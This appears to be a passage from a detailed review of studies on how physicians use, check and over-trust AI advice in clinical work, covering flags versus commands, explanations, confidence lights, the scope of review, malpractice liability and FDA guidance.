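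None of the studies described here varied when physicians saw AI summaries, draft replies or suggested orders. The earlier advice to decide what should happen to a patient before reading the draft reply is consistent with the imaging evidence, but no one has tested it for inbox messages.

Cusacovich and colleagues did not compare live advice with the same advice given later. Their set-up could easily be adapted to do this. One group of physicians would see the list from the first minute, and another only after taking the history. The researchers would then record each group's diagnoses and how many of the important questions it had asked.

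## Choosing how the advice is worded, explained and flagged

Software can present the same suggestion in different ways. If it wrongly suspects heart failure in the breathless man with the swollen calf, it might display "Order a heart ultrasound" or "Weight up 2 kg, possible fluid retention". It might also name its source, give its reasons or show a coloured light beside the text. The presentation affects how readily physicians follow the advice, and one that helps them resist bad advice can also make them less likely to follow good advice.

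### Commands and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared commands with flags in an online experiment. The participants were 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

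One group had no AI advice. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version treated all the men alike, and the researchers had trained the other to recommend the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. For some participants the advice was worded as a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and for others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

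The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased model, command | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American man, compared with white man | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) |
| Muslim man, compared with no mention of religion | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |
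| Model favoured police, compared with medical help | no advice | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians called the police for 30% of the white men, they would do so for about 40% of the African-American men. Non-experts who saw biased commands showed similar disparities (odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72), so clinical training gave no clear protection.

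The last row has the strongest result. Clinicians tended to follow the biased model's advice when it was worded as a command and to ignore it when it was worded as a flag, and the gap between 2.82 and 0.87 is far too large to be chance. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker, because a rough comparison of the intervals suggests that the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 could be chance.

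The unbiased model's advice also had less effect as a flag (odds ratio 1.57) than as a command (2.74). The experiment measured disparities and agreement with the model, not whether each man needed the police, so it can't show how much useful advice the clinicians ignored. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the biased model recommended the police unreasonably often. If so, flags might protect less well against a model that rarely makes errors.

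Unlike a command, a flag names a risk that the clinician can check against the facts of the call before deciding what to do. But the two versions also differed in quantity, since all eight calls came with a command and only some came with a flag. In a clinic, the absence of a flag could cause omission errors. A physician who sees no flag for a clot may assume that the software checked for one and found a low risk, when it may never have processed the note about the patient's calf.

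A hospital might therefore word advice as a command only when it is nearly always right and missing it could harm the patient, as with the repeat CT for a lung nodule. For less certain advice, the software could name the finding and let the physician choose the test.

### Naming the source

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October 2026 news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human. Hospitals often label AI text in the hope that physicians will check it more carefully, and these results give little support for that hope.

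Equal acceptance rates do not prove that physicians handled errors equally well, because the rates combine right and wrong recommendations. Physicians could have accepted more errors from one source while rejecting more of its good advice.

The result fits the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which bad advice did similar harm under either label. It is harder to reconcile with the study by Bruun and colleagues, in which palliative care clinicians gave more weight to an algorithm than to a colleague, perhaps because they had read that the algorithm was accurate.

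A label still helps physicians know what kind of error to expect. A colleague who writes "no leg swelling" has probably looked at the legs, whereas an LLM may write it because the notes it read don't mention swelling. A more useful label would list which notes the LLM did and didn't read, for example "Based on hospital notes. Physiotherapy notes not included." For the breathless man, that label would show the physician where to look for the missing fact. This is only a proposal, though, and physicians might learn to skip the label as they skip other small print.

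### Explanations that point to an image

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help physicians tell good AI advice from bad. In a 2023 *JAMA* study led by Sarah Jabbour, US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) gives the number of clinicians as 457, while AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572.

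The clinicians worked through two cases unaided and then saw an AI model's predictions. Some predictions came from systematically biased models, which erred in a consistent way. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that marked the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Unaided accuracy was 73%.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with prediction and marked areas |
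|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Marking the areas the model relied on recovered only 2.2 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. A marked area shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not how. Shadowing at the base of the lungs can mean pneumonia or heart failure, so a mark there is consistent with both. Two thirds of the participants also did not know that AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope, so they had little reason to distrust the marks.

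Marking the areas of a scan behind an AI's prediction adds little, even when the prediction itself helps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the marked areas. The final 0.8-point difference was not a clear improvement.

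Some studies can't show whether explanations expose the AI's errors, because the studies include no errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that only made the advice more persuasive would raise accuracy, as would one that made the advice easier to check.

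### Explanations in words

An LLM can generate a written explanation of its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three groups saw GPT-4's answers to a different prompt, which asked it to diagnose the patient, to list and explain possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes.

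| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis explained step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

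Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the steps are compared with the lists. Radiologists who saw the steps gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

The steps seem to have helped in other ways. Asking GPT-4 to give its steps made it right in one more case out of 20, which could account for up to about five points of the 7.2-point gap between the step-by-step group and the group given a bare diagnosis. Radiologists also followed correct advice at least as often when they saw the steps (91–94%, against 81–90%). The steps still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, but the advantage was no longer clear when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were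 wrong.

The figures for wrong advice also rest on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it gave steps, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and these weren't all the same cases. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the advice, but they can't be identified because radiologists recorded no answer before seeing it.

The danger of lists is the clearer finding, and one published example suggests how it arises. A 59-year-old woman had melanoma of the eye, with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and further masses in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer identified the melanoma and linked each finding to it. Its list, as Spitzer and colleagues reproduce it, put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not mention melanoma. The list also gave an argument against every diagnosis except the first, so a radiologist who weighed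 the five options fairly would have reached the wrong diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues point to older research on how people judge whether a list is complete. A list of five options can look complete, so the reader stops looking for others. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Physicians who treat an AI's list as a ranking need a reason to read past the first diagnosis.

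### When the reasoning did not help

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They gave a first diagnosis from the admission record, a second after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

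The AI's list of diagnoses raised physicians' scores overall, mainly among those who weren't haematologists. Adding the AI's reasoning brought no clear further gain. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 46), and reading the reasoning did not change this (odds ratio 54). The intervals around these ratios are very wide, at about 6 to 5,868 and 7 to 6,921 respectively.

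Those ratios don't show that the AI talked physicians out of right answers, because Yu and colleagues counted an answer as improved only if it became correct and grouped unchanged answers with worse ones. A physician who had no idea what was wrong before or after seeing ten wrong suggestions would count towards the harmful effect. The experiment shows only that reasoning about the wrong diseases seldom leads a physician to the right one.

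Physicians also gave the AI's output poor ratings when the right diagnosis was missing. They gave these ratings after the researchers had told them the answer, so the ratings don't show that they had spotted the problem themselves.

### What makes an explanation checkable

The results differ partly because the explanations gave readers different things to check. Readers can check a step such as "the patient had been blind in that eye for several years" against the case, but a mark on an X-ray contains no statement that could be false. Physicians could also check the sources CORA cited in the dermatology experiment described earlier, and they usually kept their own correct answer when none of those sources supported the AI's wrong one.

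How easily physicians can check an explanation also depends on how much they have to read. The radiologists' cases averaged 55 words plus the images, and GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. Comparing the two took about a minute at most. The haematology cases came from full admission records, and a hospital patient may have hundreds of notes. An explanation that is easy to verify in an experiment may therefore take longer to verify on a ward, unless each step links to its source.

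Whether physicians can judge an explanation also depends on what they know about the disease. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average and could tell whether a finding supported a diagnosis. Most physicians have seen too few cases of a rare blood disease to judge whether an argument for it is sound. They can confirm the facts, but they may not know which other disease would explain them better.

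Readers can miss a false statement in AI advice even when they could check it against the case. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, one case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerve and muscle. According to Bihorac, the planted advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that wasn't in the case.

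An explanation can mislead even when every step is true. The steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, because an LLM can produce a sensible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. Physicians should therefore check the facts in an explanation and not treat a good argument as evidence in itself. The explanation can also omit findings that don't fit its conclusion. For the breathless man, it could correctly cite his heart failure, weight gain and low oxygen but leave out the calf.

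Software could be required to add a line listing any findings that the leading diagnosis does not explain. For the breathless man, it would read "Not explained by heart failure: swelling in one calf." That would be more useful than a longer argument for heart failure, provided the software had processed the physiotherapist's note.

### Warnings about accuracy

A general warning that the software can be wrong seems to do little on its own. Lyell and colleagues gave medical students this warning and told them to check every alert, but most still followed the incorrect ones.

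The wording of a warning may still matter. "Right 90% of the time" and "wrong 10% of the time" are the same fact, but the second draws attention to the errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The first tested whether this kind of change in emphasis affected how participants interpreted information about the AI. The researchers conclude that warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. However, physicians have extensive medical knowledge to check the AI's answer against, which participants lacked because the disease was invented.

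Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The design partly resembles that of the first trial, but the physicians in the second could not ask the model their own questions, so everyone who opened the advice for a case read the same text.

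One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw, in the same panel, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, a numerical rating for each case's recommendation, and a traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. If a red light on sound advice also led some physicians to reject it, the gain on the flawed cases must have been larger than 15 points. The 7.6 points are roughly half of the 14 points that physicians lost because of planted errors in the first trial, though the physicians and the model were different.

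The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for most of the gain. This matters to a hospital because an accuracy figure takes almost no effort to display, while a traffic light requires three models to rate every recommendation. A high accuracy figure might even reassure physicians, as the favourable description of the algorithm may have done in Bruun's trial.

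### How the traffic light works

According to the trial's registration, three LLMs each rate their confidence in the recommendation. They are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The software averages the three ratings and compares the mean with ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets:

red if mean < test accuracy

orange if test accuracy ≤ mean < 100%

green if mean = 100%

The table applies these rules to invented ratings, assuming a test accuracy of 85%.

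| Ratings from the three models | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 99% | 99.7% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model gives the advice a very low rating, but the average nearly hides this, and the light is the same as in the third row, where all three models give very high ratings. The numerical rating beside the light helps physicians tell the two cases apart. Using the lowest rating instead of the mean would turn the second row red, but it would also show more red lights on good advice.

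The rules also compare two different things. Test accuracy is the share of questions ChatGPT answered correctly, while a confidence rating is the number a model produces when asked how sure it is. A rating of 90% is informative only if recommendations with that rating are right about 90% of the time. A hospital could check this on past cases with known diagnoses before showing the lights to anyone.

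### When the models share an error

Using three models as raters instead of one helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. If they always fail together, that figure is 20%, and the second and third models add nothing.

The models probably share some errors, because they were trained on much of the same text and all rate the recommendation from the same case description. If that description comes from a summary that leaves out the swollen calf, all three may give high confidence ratings to a diagnosis of heart failure in the breathless man. GPT-5.1 also supplies the advice and then helps to rate it.

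The trial was unlikely to reveal this weakness because the researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. The lights probably detected the planted errors better than they would detect errors that GPT-5.1 makes unprompted, which the other models may also miss.

A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, because it gives the physician a reason to stop checking. In a hypothetical example, physicians without lights follow 50% of wrong recommendations. With lights, they follow only 20% of the wrong recommendations marked red or orange because they are more careful, but 90% of those marked green because they relax.

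| 100 wrong recommendations | Followed despite red or orange | Followed with green | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lights | none shown | none shown | 50 |
| 70 get red or orange, 30 get green | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| 40 get red or orange, 60 get green | 8 | 54 | 62 |

At these rates, the lights reduce harm only if at least 58 of the 100 errors get a red or orange light. The trial's rule guards against false reassurance by showing green only when all three models have complete confidence, and the usual AI safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green. But a strict rule makes orange the normal colour, and physicians soon stop noticing a warning that is nearly always there.

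Red lights have a similar problem when errors are rare. If red appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, about nine in ten red lights would mark a real error in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong. With a tool that makes one serious mistake in 200 recommendations, only about one in 26 would. The physicians in the trial saw only six cases, so they had little chance to tire of false alarms, but a physician in a busy clinic could see dozens before the first real error.

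A hospital could instead withhold advice when the software's confidence is low, as Yu and colleagues suggest and as the online clinic at Cedars-Sinai did for some visits. This prevents physicians from following any withheld advice that is wrong, but they also lose any that is right, often in the difficult cases where they most need help.

### Making the physician pause

A warning can also interrupt the physician. Red warnings at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi required a click, but this had little effect until coaching and feedback followed.

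A compulsory delay has a similar limitation. Software can disable the "sign" button for ten seconds, but it can't make the physician spend that time reviewing the recommendation. Applying the delay to 100 items a day would add about 17 minutes. Limiting it to ten high-risk items would add less than two minutes, and the delay would be less likely to become routine.

A pause is more likely to help if the physician has to do something that requires reading the record. Before signing the order for the breathless man's heart ultrasound, the physician might have to name one recent finding that heart failure does not explain. A physician who had read only summary A would need to open the notes to find one, such as the physiotherapist's day-old remark about the calf. A clinic that tries this prompt can check its logs to see whether physicians open the notes or just type "none".

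## Deciding what physicians must review and who is responsible

Prompts and pauses take up physicians' time, so a hospital has to decide which AI output needs a physician's review. Reviewing everything isn't necessarily safest, because physicians who have too much to read miss more errors, and they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Three views on review

The AMA has suggested to US lawmakers that physicians should actively review and validate AI output, according to Lagasse (2025) in *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that in June 2026 delegates directed the AMA to press for laws requiring autonomous AI tools, including those that diagnose or prescribe, to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction.

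The AMA's case rests on more than accuracy. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports the argument of the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition. In a survey cited in the same article, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This doesn't show whether they catch errors in those recommendations. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that clinicians don't always review it effectively or consistently.

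Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who objected that wrong information misleads physicians regardless of its source, propose basing the amount of review on the task. They sort tasks into four zones according to whether the physician or the AI is more accurate and whether the two make different mistakes. The table gives a plain reading of what each combination implies.

| | Mistakes mostly differ | Mistakes mostly coincide |
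|---|---|---|
| Physician more accurate | Physician decides, and the AI points out what the physician may have missed | Physician decides, and the AI adds little |
| AI more accurate | Someone looks closely at the cases where the two disagree | Review corrects little and may overturn right answers, so the hospital audits a sample |

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the physician in 25. If the physician is also wrong in all 10 of the AI's error cases, review can't correct any of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the physician will be right in seven or eight of those 10, and a perfect way of settling disagreements would leave only two or three wrong answers. But exactly one of them would be right in about 30 cases, and in about 22 of those it would be the AI. A physician who always kept their own answer would still be right in only 75 cases, the same as without AI.

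Final authority is therefore valuable only if physicians know when to defer to the AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call disagreements between clinicians and AI a particularly thorny issue. In many cases, further evidence will help more than a rule about whose judgment prevails. For example, if the physician suspects a clot and the AI suspects heart failure, a scan can settle the disagreement.

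Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that physicians should eventually give up some decisions altogether. Their August 2026 *JAMA* perspective, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, names five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do these better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, and think physicians who try to correct the AI will probably make its results worse.

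Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports two reasons for their view. People, especially experts, often override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the four make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

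### When review lowers accuracy

Whether review raises or lowers accuracy depends on two counts:

change in right answers = AI errors corrected − right AI answers overturned

Suppose a physician corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. The table applies these invented rates to 100 cases.

| AI alone, right answers | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right answers after review |
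|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 3.5 | 78.5 |
| 90 | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5 |
| 98 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 93.9 |

At these rates, review starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time. This happens even though the physician performs as well as before, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the physician might wrongly change.

The count ignores how serious each mistake is, so a hospital also needs to know which errors physicians correct.

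In at least one study, physicians who reviewed and edited diagnoses from g-AMIE, Google's system, made them worse more often than they improved them.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

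This supports Emanuel and his co-authors on one point, but people in these experiments still did better on average with AI than without it, even though they did worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved LLMs. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions. Tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text, went better, though few experiments tested them. A draft reply involves both kinds of task, because the physician edits a text and also decides whether the patient should come in.

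Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. That result gives hospitals no reason to expect adding a physician to improve accuracy. But it doesn't show that removing the physician would be safer, since a team that only matches the AI on average may still catch its most dangerous errors.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis that focuses on LLMs. The trials it cites range from brain MRI to reports on electrical tests of muscles and the writing of clinical notes. A hospital can't use an average across such different tasks to decide which of them need review. The individual trials are more useful for that, and three of them compared physicians using an LLM with the LLM alone.

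Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a 2024 diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, only two points higher than physicians without it, and that difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). It looks as if the physicians ignored nearly perfect advice.

But the physicians in the 2024 trial wrote their own prompts, whereas when GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote the prompt and gave it the whole case. Some physicians may therefore never have seen the answer that scored 92%. Everett and colleagues later gave a customised GPT-4 the full text of cases from the same trial and showed physicians its complete answer. Those physicians scored within five points of the AI alone. In Goh's 2025 trial on treatment decisions, physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Much of the gap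 in 2024 therefore probably came from how physicians consulted the model. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 2024 result is best treated as a historical finding.

People in this debate also compare the physician and AI together with different baselines. Rodman and Zwaan, in an article summarised in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, ask whether the pair does better than the physician alone, while Emanuel and his co-authors ask whether it does better than the AI alone. In Everett's trial, the pair did better than physicians alone but not better than the AI alone. A hospital considering giving physicians an AI tool needs the first comparison, and one considering dropping physician review needs the second.

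### Why vignette scores do not settle the question

In a vignette, someone has already decided which facts matter. "GPT-4 alone" worked from a clinician's one-page summary of a real patient's case. In a clinic, the AI would have to get those facts from a patient who may forget the operation three weeks ago, or from a record that describes a swollen calf as "probably from the operation".

Some newer systems take the history themselves. Medical Economics reports that in 159 simulated consultations, physician reviewers judged that Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaints well in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians tested against it. That answers part of the objection, but the patients were actors, and the consultations took place by typed chat, which few physicians use to take a history. With real patients at Cedars-Sinai's online clinic, physicians did better than the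 AI when the patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call.

Several of the comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. The results show that AI is good at diagnosing deliberately difficult cases, but they don't establish how it would handle a morning of patients with sore throats, one of whom is seriously ill.

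Scores also reward complete answers, and an LLM will readily list the findings for and against three diagnoses. A physician who writes less may score lower even though the patient would be no worse off. Each vignette has one agreed answer, so the scores don't measure how well a physician or an AI deals with a real patient, who may reasonably refuse a treatment or prefer to wait a week.

Vignettes can also underestimate AI's performance. Many published tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, often without instructions suited to the task, so a hospital can't assume that today's AI would fall as far short in practice as critics expect. Hospitals still lack a trial that randomly assigns real patients' cases to full review, review of disagreements only, or an audit of a sample, and then counts missed diagnoses and harm.

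### A routine reply, an incidental finding and a suspected stroke

The four zones suit single decisions better than whole jobs, as three tasks show.

If a patient asks whether he can take his blood pressure tablet before a fasting blood test, an LLM will probably answer as accurately as a tired physician, and an error is unlikely to do much harm. Reading every such reply leaves less attention for other messages. Suppose a physician has an hour to review 120 drafts, 90 of them this simple. Reading them all leaves 30 seconds for each. If the physician reads only the 30 harder drafts and a sample of nine simple ones, each gets about 92 seconds.

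It is hard to tell which messages are simple. "I've felt tired for three weeks" sounds routine, but it may be a sign of bleeding if the patient takes apixaban. LLM drafts have been weakest at judging urgency and asking questions, and physicians are better placed to do both, so physicians should decide how to answer messages that report a new symptom. A clinic could sort messages with the same kind of rules it might use to withhold risky drafts, and audit replies in both groups. Clinics don't yet have evidence to support sending replies to simple messages without physician review, because nobody has published a separate error rate for them.

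An incidental finding, such as the smoker's 7-millimetre lung nodule, involves two decisions. The first is whether the scan shows a nodule. Software may detect one that a radiologist overlooks while searching for a clot, and a radiologist may recognise that a "nodule" is an old scar visible on earlier scans. Because their mistakes differ, it makes sense for both to read the scan and for someone to recheck any conflicting results.

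The second decision is when to repeat the scan. For most patients, this means applying a guideline and remembering to book the appointment, and software that checks every report can prevent missed bookings. A physician could then concentrate on the exceptions, such as patients who already have cancer. The Fleischner Society's guidelines don't apply to them, so a physician needs to decide on their follow-up.

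Some radiologists would instead divide whole scans between AI and doctors. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal in which the AI reads first, the doctor reads first, or each takes different cases, with AI perhaps clearing the normal ones. The danger is that software that looks only for clots would clear the smoker's scan because it shows none.

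Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object to handing any easy cases over to AI. They argue that physicians would be left with only the hardest diagnoses while losing the practice that keeps them competent. Losing easy cases would be especially serious for trainees, who learn from them what normal looks like. A department could keep some of these cases for physicians to read without AI, which would also show whether their skills were declining.

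Physicians have little time to review anything when they suspect a stroke. Most strokes come from a blocked artery, and a drug that dissolves the clot can limit the damage, but the same drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed. Software that finds a likely blockage on a scan can alert the stroke team while a radiologist is still reading the scan. If the alert is wrong, the team loses a few minutes. Nobody should have to approve the alert first, since waiting for approval would use up the time the alert is meant to save.

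The treatment decision is different because a mistake can be fatal and cannot be reversed. Toma and Yusupov had five general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpret a head CT. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When the models graded each other's answers, they disagreed about what the scan showed. The test used one scan and no purpose-built stroke software, so it gives no error rate, but it suggests that a second LLM would be a poor substitute for the radiologist. The physician who decides on treatment should look at the scan itself, and the absence of an alert should never delay that review.

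### Who takes the blame

In a US malpractice case over a decision that AI influenced, jurors ask whether the physician was as careful as a competent physician would have been. Hospitals and vendors can share the blame, and their choices largely determine how well physicians can review AI output. For example, a hospital that allows 30 seconds to review each AI-drafted reply limits how carefully physicians can check it, even though the reply goes out under the physician's name.

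An experiment with mock jurors shows how this might affect physicians' choices. Michael Bernstein, Michael Bruno and colleagues had 282 people read about an invented lawsuit over a 50-year-old patient, according to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The AI had found an abnormality and the radiologist had not. Some participants read that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, while others read that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State describes the study in *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

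About 75% of participants found against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53% found against the one who read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap is roughly 11 to 33 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Real juries might behave differently, because they hear from experts and lawyers and have to agree on a verdict.

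The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, but jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had done two readings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as deliberate judgement and a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Passive deference is an odd description of the single reading, though, because the radiologist had just overruled the AI.

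Reading the scan first without the AI also lets the radiologist form an independent view, so this legally safer practice may also be medically safer, though it takes more time. But jurors see only the record, and the entry for the first reading would be the same whether the radiologist studied the scan or spent two seconds on it.

The larger incentive is to agree with the AI. Even after two readings, more than half of the participants found against a radiologist who had dismissed a correct warning. Dismissing a false alarm gives a radiologist no legal protection, because nobody sues over a correct decision. Suppose software flags 100 scans for bleeding and 10 of the flags are right. A radiologist who accepts all 100 will never be sued for dismissing a correct warning, but 90 patients will have further scans or a hospital stay they didn't need. A cautious radiologist might behave this way,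 though the experiment didn't test whether radiologists do.

It also leaves out cases where the AI misses the abnormality. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would reduce liability in those cases. If jurors forgive a radiologist who missed what the AI also missed, agreeing with the AI will look safer whether or not it flags an abnormality.

Telling jurors how often the software is wrong could weaken this incentive. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, information about the AI's error rates made the radiologist seem less to blame. A radiologist who can show that nine in ten flags are false alarms has a much better explanation for dismissing one. Hospitals would have to measure that rate in their own patients, which they need to do anyway.

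### What the US rules require

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, which the FDA (2026) sets out in its guidance. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of the four criteria can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

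The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The current and 2022 versions both cover commission and omission errors and warn that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. The table shows what changed.

| | 2022 text | Text of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the FDA discusses automation bias | Mainly under the third criterion, whether the software supports the professional's judgement or directs it | Under the fourth criterion, whether the professional can review the basis |
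| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, with a warning that users are more likely to accept a single output | No such warning. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | Acceptable in some cases, such as the risk of future heart disease, but not for an event in the next 24 hours |
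| An urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |

The FDA's 2022 guidance already put the limit on urgent decisions under the fourth criterion, and it gave the same reason as the revised guidance, that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) mistakenly describes the limit as having been moved there in the revision, but correctly notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

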